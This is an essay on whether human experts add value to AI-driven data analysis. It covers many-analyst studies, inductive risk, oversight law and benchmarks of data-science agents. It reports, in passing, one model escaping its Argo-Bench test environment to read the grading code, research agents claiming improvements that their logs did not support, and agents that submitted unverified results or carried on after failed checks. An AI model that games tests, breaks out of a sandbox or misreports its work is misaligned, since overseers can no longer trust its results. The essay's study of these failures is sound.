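Both columns use the same model and differ only in the treatment of the 300 people at 25% risk. The higher cut-off produces more correct decisions, but it would cost an ordinary bank £150,000. Accuracy counts every error equally, so an analyst who maximises it has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a default is no worse than a lost customer. A lender can find its own gains and losses in its accounts, but how much the applicants' losses should count depends on the lender's purpose and whom it is accountable to.

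### Whether to act

Suppose a model forecasts that one of the grocery chain's stores will lose £200,000 next year, and its forecasts for that store have always been within £10,000. Closing the store would avoid that loss but leave the neighbourhood without a food shop. The chain could also keep it open, shorten its hours or ask the council for help. A more accurate forecast would give the chain a better estimate of the loss, but the chain would still have to decide whether keeping the store open is worth the money.

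Sometimes the decision is whether to accept a finding at all. If an analyst runs 50 versions of a model and 15 support a claim, they still need a rule for deciding whether to accept it. Studies that give many analysts the same data show how much the conclusion can depend on that rule and on earlier choices.

### One dataset, many analysts

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 research teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significantly higher odds for players with dark skin, and nine did not. The teams used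 21 different combinations of control variables, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained why their results differed.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed most of the spread in results to an unclear question, which left teams to choose what to measure. One team could reasonably ask whether players with dark skin get more red cards overall, and another whether referees treat two otherwise similar players differently. Once Auspurg and Brüderl defined the question precisely, the results fell within a narrow range.

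However, a precise question does not always produce agreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) specified exactly which quantity to estimate and had four language models analyse three datasets, including the football one, in 4,946 runs. An AI auditor accepted 67% of the runs as methodologically sound. For a dataset on television news and political views, even the accepted runs included both positive and negative estimates of the effect. But when the researchers gave the models one human team's full method for the football data, the estimates clustered around that team's result.

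*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI on the football question. Three data scientists read the 29 human reports and scored each conclusion from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored its own conclusions on the same scale. Counting scores above 50 as a yes, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI ones answered yes. The AI's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. The football study is famous, so its results may have been in the model's training data.

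A second comparison uses a study in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the same task and compared these runs with 20 of the human teams. A negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

| Analysts | Clearly negative | No clear effect | Clearly positive |
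|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| Codex, 20 runs | 23% | 61% | 16% |

Codex's results were spread much like the human teams' results. Claude Code fitted about three times as many models as Codex or the human teams but found far fewer positive effects. The agents explored some choices less than people did. Only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's included Eastern European countries, compared with 25% of the human teams. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes instead. The agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

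AI analysts disagree for much the same reasons as human analysts, though often over a narrower range. Agreement among them can be misleading. In Gao and Xiao's study, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured volume in shares, but only 60 of the 150 Claude agents did. The middle half of the Codex estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for Claude. A company that used only Codex would see near-unanimous results and might never learn that measuring volume in dollars would have reversed the answer. Letting agents read one another's work does not solve the problem. After Gao and Xiao showed them five highly rated reports, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars.

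The person who writes the instructions can also steer the result. Bertran and colleagues told some of their AI analysts that the hypothesis was probably false and others to find support for it by almost any means. The share of runs reporting support differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs told to find support, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Telling the AI only that the hypothesis was plausible had a modest effect.

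Alizadeh and colleagues found that steering an AI towards a hypothesis can change its conclusion while barely changing its estimates. With neutral instructions, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that immigration reduced support for social policy. When the instructions asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, 18 of 20 did. Codex changed little, from 3 runs to 5. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were clearly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which could be due to chance. Half of its conclusions under the neutral instructions cited a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant, but only two did under the new instructions. Claude Code followed its instructions, but someone who read only its conclusion would not know what they were. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact instructions along with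 the code and data.

### Inductive risk

A rule fixed in advance prevents this kind of drift, but someone has to decide how strict it should be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision is partly ethical:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
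3. Accepting a hypothesis therefore means deciding that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In Rudner's example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

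In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise, arguing that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. This seems to suit the loan example, where the model estimates a 25% risk and the lender chooses the cut-off. But Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about what the probability is.

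In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas replied more practically that scientists make uncertain judgements long before they have a probability to report. In her main example, pathologists examined liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which samples showed tumours. Counting the doubtful samples as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while leaving them out risks harm to the public. Any probability calculated later depends on those judgements. The retailer makes a similar, smaller judgement when it deletes a snowstorm week as an error. Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a chemical to be safe does not justify calling a sample healthy.

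A human may not have to make these judgements, because an AI system can list the doubtful choices, run the analysis each way and report which ones matter. Gao and Xiao built a system to do this for published papers. One agent lists the choices the researchers could have made, another decides which are defensible before seeing any results, a third runs the combinations and a fourth checks the code. For ten papers, the system listed 1,857 options and produced 1,755 estimates, at a median cost of $56 a paper. The checking agents found substantive errors before human reviewers saw the same work. In one paper, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the researchers' definition of the outcome, but only 2% of those that used another.

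Such systems still miss some analytic choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs fell outside their fixed list of categories, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran each paper only once with a single AI auditor, so it cannot show whether a second run would list the same choices. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a language model's analysis can change even when the instructions and settings stay the same, though it tested only one task.

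These are limits on ability, and better systems may overcome them. Taback replies that someone will always have to frame questions and take responsibility, however capable the tools become. That shows the tasks will remain, but not who should do them. An AI system that deletes an outlier is already weighing one mistake against another. We can conclude that a person should decide how much each mistake matters only if we also accept that this decision belongs to the people who bear the consequences or to someone who answers to them. That premise concerns authority rather than ability, so it would apply equally to a very capable AI.

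### Being answerable and being open to challenge

According to the accountability argument, when a decision harms someone, somebody should have to explain it, put it right and bear the consequences. An AI system cannot pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its decisions. This holds even if AI can document its reasons far more fully than a busy loan officer, because a full record makes it easier to hold that person or organisation to account but cannot take their place.

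An organisation can be accountable for a decision that no employee reviewed, so the argument from accountability supports less than people often claim. A carmaker can be liable for automatic brakes, and a bank could accept liability for automated loan refusals. Accountability does require someone with both the authority to change the cut-off and enough understanding to defend it, but it doesn't require an expert to check every loan.

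The person affected by a decision may also want to contest it. A loan applicant might say that the default on her record belongs to someone with the same name. An AI system could check this, perhaps faster and more patiently than a call centre. Or she might accept that the record is correct but object to the bank using her postcode. An AI system could assess that objection too, and even propose a new rule. But unless the bank lets the system change its lending policy, she needs to reach someone who can. If the bank does let it, she needs a way to challenge that arrangement. Some people would add that respect requires giving anyone who faces a serious decision a hearing from another human being, and evidence that the AI decides appeals more accurately would not refute that claim.

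### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

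The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a firm could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 could therefore apply to SCHUFA even though the lender took the final step.

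Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include those that score people for credit or screen job applicants, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were originally to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

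California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover matters such as credit and employment, including dismissal. They took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making. For a decision to count as human, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. California's 2026 measure on firing is narrower and targets employers that rely on AI alone to dismiss workers. The governor vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have restricted the same practice.

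### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect of them, an empirical claim that depends on how often reviewers catch errors. The second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by saying that a person will review its output, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

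Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, shares the worry and calls such review "procedural theater". To improve the conditions for review, he wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot failures after long use of a system, and to make sure staff can use their right to overrule it in practice. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks Article 14 pays too much attention to the relationship between one person and one machine. In her view, good oversight depends on professionals consulting one another, working with developers and dealing with the people their decisions affect. Both are opinion pieces, and neither tests its proposal.

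Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Defenders of existing law could point out that Article 14 is only one of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which also cover data quality, accuracy and risk management. Abolishing human review because it often fails would leave the loan applicant with nobody to appeal to.

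The health-risk algorithm shows where Green's objection is strongest. Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors, who had discretion over many enrolments, corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than changing the predicted outcome would have. A doctor looking at one patient's score was unlikely to notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict for a whole population, so someone had to examine that choice before the system went into use.

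### Contribution and responsibility

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that even a very good record of who did what would not show who was responsible. One of his examples is peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. A reviewer may use AI to polish the wording of criticisms she worked out herself, while another may submit AI-generated criticisms that he couldn't defend. A record can show where each criticism came from, but not whether a reviewer checked an AI's objection and agreed with it, which would make it her own.

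In lending, too, how much someone contributes can differ from how much responsibility they have. A manager who approves a loan cut-off after reading one page may have contributed almost nothing to the analysis and still be fully responsible for the policy. A clerk who types every refusal letter but cannot change the cut-off has done a lot of work and has little responsibility for the result. Methods for dividing a joint gain between people and AI measure each one's effect on the result, which differs from both work done and responsibility. The planners in the invented forecasting trial made the AI's results 5 points worse, yet they might still have to answer for the orders.

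People's sense of who is to blame is also unreliable. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants, who imagined a two-member team at a bank making a mistake with loans. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. They seemed to see the AI as having less freedom to act. The scenarios were hypothetical and the studies were not preregistered, but the results suggest that a reviewer may be blamed more because they are the only person involved.

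Ye proposes that institutions identify in advance which judgements a particular person must be able to explain, endorse and correct. For the lender, these would include what counts as a default, how much a wrongful refusal matters and when staff may make an exception. AI could draft all three, but that person would still need enough time and knowledge to reject the drafts.

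## AI agents tested alone on expert analysis

Many organisations keep experts involved for accountability and because they expect an AI agent working alone to produce worse analysis. Researchers test this expectation with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A benchmark can measure how well the AI performs alone, but it shows what experts add only if people also attempt the tasks under comparable conditions.

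### A competition between teams and agents

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that did have human entrants. AgentDS consists of 17 prediction challenges in commerce, food production, healthcare, insurance, manufacturing and retail banking. The tasks included forecasting demand, estimating how long food would keep and predicting which patients would return to hospital. Each challenge has a main data table and additional material such as photographs, customer reviews or PDF documents. In October 2025, 29 teams with 80 members competed for ten days. They could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 attempts at each challenge.

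The challenges use different measures of accuracy, so the organisers converted each team's rank into a score:

q = (n + 1 − r) / n

Here n is the number of teams that entered the challenge and r is the team's rank. With 15 entrants, the winner scores 1, the runner-up 0.93 and the last team 0.07. A team that skips the challenge scores 0. The overall score averages the challenges within each industry and then averages the six industries.

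After the competition, Luo and colleagues ran eight AI systems on the same challenges without human help. Five language models each received one prompt per challenge and wrote a complete program in reply. Three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, could also run their code, inspect the results and revise their approach. The ranks below are where each system would have finished if it had been the only one added to the 29 teams.

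| Entrant | Overall score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (one prompt) | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (one prompt) | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (one prompt) | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (one prompt) | 0.216 | 14 |
| GPT-4o (one prompt) | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | 0.156 | 15 |

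Luo and colleagues identify four human contributions in the teams' code and reports. People diagnosed what was wrong with a model. Some teams, for example, worked out that the test data differed from the training data before asking an AI to write the correction. People also added knowledge from outside the data, such as the normal ranges for vital signs. They rejected AI suggestions, including elaborate sets of new variables that made the predictions worse when tested. And they sometimes distrusted their own test scores, choosing a model that looked slightly less accurate because they suspected that the leading one had fitted chance patterns.

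These accounts are plausible, but they come from the teams themselves, and nobody reran an entry without the human step. The claim about outside knowledge is the least certain. The normal range for blood pressure is missing from patient records, but language models have learned from many medical textbooks that state it. The person may have contributed only the idea of using the range.

### Whether the comparison was fair

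The organisers designed the data so that generic methods would do badly. They simulated each dataset and used the images, documents and other files to encode some of the hidden variables that drive the outcome. They then checked that a standard method applied to the main table alone did badly. The competition can therefore measure how well agents perform when crucial facts are outside the table, but not how often that happens in a real bank or hospital.

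The agents had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while the teams had ten days. The language models that received a single prompt were at a greater disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where possible and showed them only four rows of each table and the file names of the images. The teams were also at a disadvantage, because they competed in October 2025 and most of the AI systems in the table run on models released in 2026.

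The ranks, however, make the agents look better than they were. A team that won all three healthcare challenges and skipped everything else would have scored 1/6, or 0.167, which is above the median team's 0.156, so most teams must have skipped many challenges. The teams that entered a given challenge always averaged slightly above 0.5 on it. MorphMind's score of 0.510 is therefore about that of a typical entrant, even though it ranked ninth, ahead of 21 of the 29 teams.

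Xun Xian and Jie Ding, who co-wrote the paper, are affiliated with AIScientists Inc., which developed MorphMind, as the paper discloses. Their affiliation is a reason for caution about the finding that MorphMind did better than Claude Code and the suggestion that specialised tools can beat general ones. But it gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the human teams' lead over the agents.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone. The competition did not test this, because no group had to work without AI and so there is no score for people alone. The best team's score of 0.860 shows that some people with AI and ten days can do far better than an agent with ten minutes. It is unknown how much of that lead came from expertise and how much from the extra time and the 100 attempts.

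### The roof that was missing from the table

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2025), shows how such data work. It simulated 2,000 insured homes, and the task is to predict next year's insurance losses. A table gives each home's value, age, wall type and storm risk, along with a credit score. The table omits roof condition (good, fair or bad), which is visible only in an overhead picture made by an image generator.

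The roof is overwhelmingly important in the formulas behind the data. A bad roof multiplies the expected number of claims by e^2.4, or about 11, and the average claim size by e^2, or about 7.4, so the expected loss is about 81 times that of an otherwise identical home with a good roof. Wooden walls instead of brick raise the expected loss by 2%.

Luo and colleagues scored the predictions with the normalised Gini coefficient, which measures how well the predicted ranking of homes matches their ranking by actual loss. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

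| What the prediction used | Score |
|---|---|
| Table only | 0.38 |
| Table, with images sorted automatically into three groups | 0.50 |
| Table, with roof condition read by GPT-4o mini | 0.73 |
| Table, with image features from CLIP | 0.77 |
| Table, with true roof condition | 0.83 |
| True roof condition and the formulas themselves | 0.84 |

The study calls the first row "agentic AI" and presents the next four as methods that a human data scientist might use, but it tested neither an AI agent nor a person. The "agent" was a random forest, a standard prediction method, that received only the table. The score of 0.83 is for a hypothetical person who judges every roof correctly.

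AI could also have supplied most of the gain that the study credits to human knowledge. Labels from GPT-4o mini, a small AI model, account for 77% of the rise from 0.38 to 0.83. Features from CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, account for 87% and required no human input about roofs. The person would still have to think of looking at the pictures. AgentDS provides some evidence that agents don't think of this, since they made poor use of the images in its insurance and commerce challenges. If that is all they lack, an insurer might solve the problem by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to look at the images.

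### Six days on an unanswered question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more time, and questions that were not designed to mislead them. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers about AI. To answer each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. One of the questions, which matters to anyone who uses a predictive model, was how to detect that incoming data no longer resemble the data the model learned from.

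The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. On the detection question, the agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

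More checking by AI did not help much. Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again. The reviews listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a real dataset to test its ideas on, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes to data. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. It spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one properly.

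Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative claim. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They released the reviews and what they could of the agents' logs so that others could check their interpretation. Beforehand, they had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered one prediction question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so the group had underestimated the agents' engineering.

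Agents in everyday use often have human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents over the previous six months. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with unclear outcomes. The company takes the figure to mean that agents still need a lot of steering. However, an intervention could be a vital correction or just a change of mind, so the figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without one. It also implies that agents completed a substantial minority of these tasks without intervention.

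### A simulated company with real consequences

The models in those studies are no longer the strongest. Newer benchmarks include models released in September 2026 and have harder tasks than earlier benchmarks. Many of the earlier ones tested only whether an AI could turn a question into a database query. On one of these, Spider 2.0-Snow, the best score has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%.

That figure comes from *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and a database of 235 tables. An agent receives a request like one a manager might write and has to find the relevant records, analyse them and act, for example by banning fraudulent accounts, forecasting next month's courier pay or dividing up a bonus budget. The simulation includes facts that the agent cannot see, such as which couriers stole orders,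 so the graders can score many of these decisions by their consequences.

The benchmark has 210 tasks, each scored out of 100, and a task counts as solved at 95 or above. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models, solved about a third of the tasks.

| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.8% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 24.8% | 9.5% |
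| Average score, all tasks | 59.5 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 49.5 | 17.3 |
| Forecasting | 35.3 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 38.4 | 2.5 |
| Fraud | 66.1 | 62.5 | 48.0 | 47.6 | 23.7 |
| Finance | 90.0 | 75.6 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 57.0 |
| Dashboards | 84.6 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 63.4 | 21.5 |
| Compliance | 81.6 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 23.8 |

The failures are often subtle. In one task, the company wanted to cut $9.6 million from its annual spending on courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra found that the company had withheld bonuses at random in some areas and hours, used this to estimate their effect, and cut them where they bought the fewest extra hours of work. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it must offer when couriers are scarce. Astra's plan would have lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the connection with surge pay, and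 its plan would have saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million.

Another task is to determine whether discounts paid off for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, although the contract stays on record for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing runs used the contract dates to decide who was a member. Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded by reconstructing membership from billing records and checking the result against orders that had received a member's benefit. Sol also started with the contract dates, but began again after finding 1,057 orders by supposed members that had received no benefit.

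Forecasting was the weakest area for the leading models, partly because they were overconfident. Their ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so only 44.8% of the time. A retailer that used such ranges to set its stock would keep too little in reserve.

The tasks share one simulated world, and each model attempted each task only once per setting, so small differences between models mean little. All five authors work for the company TextQL. They say the benchmark compares agents and does not estimate how well one would perform on a real company's data. *DSAgentBench* (August 2026), which requires agents to work across ordinary desktop software as well as write code, also found low success rates even for the strongest systems.

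### When a check says stop

An analyst sometimes has to abandon an analysis. For example, when a factory wants to know why its parts vary in size, an engineer first checks the measuring gauge. By one industry standard, the gauge should account for no more than 30% of the measured variation and distinguish at least five sizes. If it fails, the data may reflect the gauge more than the parts, and the engineer should stop and fix the gauge.

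*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 industrial tasks built around checks that determine whether an analysis should continue. It includes pairs of datasets for the same point in the same project, one that passes the check and one that fails it, so an agent that always continues or always stops will get one dataset in each pair wrong. Across 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the analysis should continue and 19% of the time when it should stop or change course.

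The agents usually failed even when they had done the check correctly. In 272 of the cases that called for stopping or changing course, the agent reported the check's result accurately, but in 201 of these it still took the wrong route. The scoring is strict, since running a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the final report ignores the result. Experts who read a sample of reports without knowing which model had produced them were more lenient. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases (uncertainty range 31% to 61%).

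Part of the problem may be that the agents assumed success meant finishing the analysis. When the instructions said that a justified stop would count as completing the task, Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%. But it also stopped more often when it should have continued, and its accuracy in those cases fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models all stayed below 50% on decisions to stop or change course. In a smaller set of genetics tasks, three OpenAI models did much better at stopping when the instructions spelled out the rules and the consequences of breaking them. Better instructions can evidently reduce this failure, but organisations need to check that the agent still continues when it should.

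### Four kinds of failure

The failures in these studies fall into four groups: missing information, poor choice of method, unverified results and misread purpose. No benchmark counts failures by these groups across successive models, so there is only indirect evidence of which kinds have become less common.

Agents have improved most at choosing a method, at least for standard analysis. The agents in AgentDS tended to apply the same few prediction methods to everything. In Argo-Bench, by contrast, Tomitsuka and colleagues report that many failing runs used sound methods on the wrong record, quantity or objective. Astra's analysis of courier bonuses, for example, was sophisticated, but it minimised the cost of each hour of work, which was not the company's goal. Agents still choose methods poorly where there is no standard approach, as Kirgis and colleagues found in small, hand-picked experiments.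 The overconfident forecasts are also a failure of method.

Newer models are also better at finding information in unexpected places in the records, such as the seven days of grace for members, but they have more trouble noticing that something is missing. One task asks how many location reports the couriers' app sent each month. The app reports every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly reports. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got every month wrong, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 added the missing reports back. Even a better model could not recover a fact that leaves no trace in the data, such as a manager's private information about a burst pipe.

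Unverified results remain common, although agents now run more checks. Astra noticed the gap in the location reports, wrote that its count did not establish how many the app had sent, and submitted the count anyway. The agents in the factory tasks also checked the gauge and carried on regardless. The newest models were no better at this by default, since all 13 scored between 10% and 25% on decisions to stop or change course. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared the improvements that research agents claimed with the results in their own logs and found that only 16% to 29% were real. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, however, the main agent had instructions to double-check its assistants' work, and it caught all five false results they reported.

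Progress on misread purpose is uneven. Opus 5.5 identified why the company paid courier bonuses and Astra did not, though both models were released in the same month and received the same prompt. Each model was run only once, so the difference might not recur. A misread purpose is particularly hard for a reviewer to spot because the calculations are correct and the report answers a sensible question, though not the one that was asked.

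### What a known answer leaves out

A benchmark can score agents automatically only after someone has chosen the question and established the right answer. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for particle physics, scores agents against an expert's analysis without further human review, but experts first had to choose the analyses and define a correct result. The same is true in business. Argo-Bench scores a list of banned accounts by the fraud losses it prevents minus the revenue lost from customers banned by mistake. A company that, like the credit union, also counted the harm to those customers might prefer a different list.

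An average score also doesn't show how much each task matters. *AgenticDataBench*, described in a July 2026 paper, has 344 tasks, including 102 from real work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Those 102 were chosen for the variety of skills they require. This is a good way to find an agent's weaknesses, but the average gives a rare task worth millions the same weight as a routine one.

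An agent can give a correct answer without understanding the problem. *EurekaBench* (2026) scores agents on how accurately they predict scientific data and, separately, on whether the mechanisms they propose support the right scientific insights. On its astrophysics problems, five agents had similar accuracy (67.1% to 69.8%), but their insight scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4%. An agent that predicts well for the wrong reasons may fail when conditions change, like the model that attributes yoghurt sales to the heat when the discount caused them. An agent can also get the right answer by finding the answer key. During development of Argo-Bench, one model escaped its test environment and read the grading code. The builders then isolated the environment more securely.

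The known answer may be wrong. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the published reference queries for Spider 2.0-Snow, so some high scores on older benchmarks may reflect agreement with mistakes. Simulating a company avoids this problem because the builders know what happened in it, but they also decide what it contains. Tomitsuka and colleagues deliberately left out obsolete tables and contradictory figures, and their three consultants considered this omission the biggest difference from real companies' systems. In a real company, the right figure may depend on an unwritten convention that only an experienced employee knows.

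Argo-Bench and DMAIC-Bench also provide no scores for human analysts doing the same tasks, alone or with an agent. Opus 5.5 left 65% of the Argo-Bench tasks unsolved, and an expert might solve some of these or fail them too. The closest thing to a test of human help is a version of the bonus task whose prompt included the purpose of the bonuses and the fact that the company had withheld some at random. With this information, the average score across models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. A manager could have supplied both facts in two sentences, but the people who wrote the prompt had built the simulation and already knew which facts the agent needed.

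## Experiments comparing people, AI and both together

To measure what an analyst would add to an agent's work, researchers need the same three scores as in the invented forecasting trial. In the simplest design, they randomly assign people to work alone or with the AI, and they run the AI by itself on the same cases. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be better or worse at the job than people who don't. All three groups also need the same data and comparable time, which the AgentDS competition did not provide.

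An experiment without an AI-alone group can show augmentation but not synergy. In the invented example, the planners scored 60 alone and 70 with the AI. Without testing the AI alone, we couldn't tell whether it would have scored 65, in which case the combination beat both, or 90, in which case the planners made its forecasts much worse.

The AI-alone score is harder to establish for a language model than for a predictive model. A bank's risk model produces the same number for an applicant whoever runs it, but a language model's output depends on the prompt someone writes. In Argo-Bench, two extra facts in the prompt about courier bonuses more than tripled the average score. Researchers who give the AI a poor prompt will underrate it, and they may report synergy that a better prompt would have removed.

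### The 2024 meta-analysis

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only studies that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07, roughly the range of averages compatible with the data). If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented trial, the combination scores on average 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

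The supplement to the meta-analysis also compares the combination with the AI alone, which is the added value of the expert.

| Combination compared with | All 370 effects | AI stronger alone (249) | People stronger alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.53 | 2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

(When the AI is stronger, the last two rows measure the same thing. They differ slightly because each comes from a separate statistical model.)

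On average, people improved on the AI by 0.30, but the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. Where people were already better than the AI, they improved on its results, and the AI helped them too. In the other two thirds of comparisons, they made the AI's results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In addition, when the AI is stronger, it is right more often than the person in cases where they disagree.

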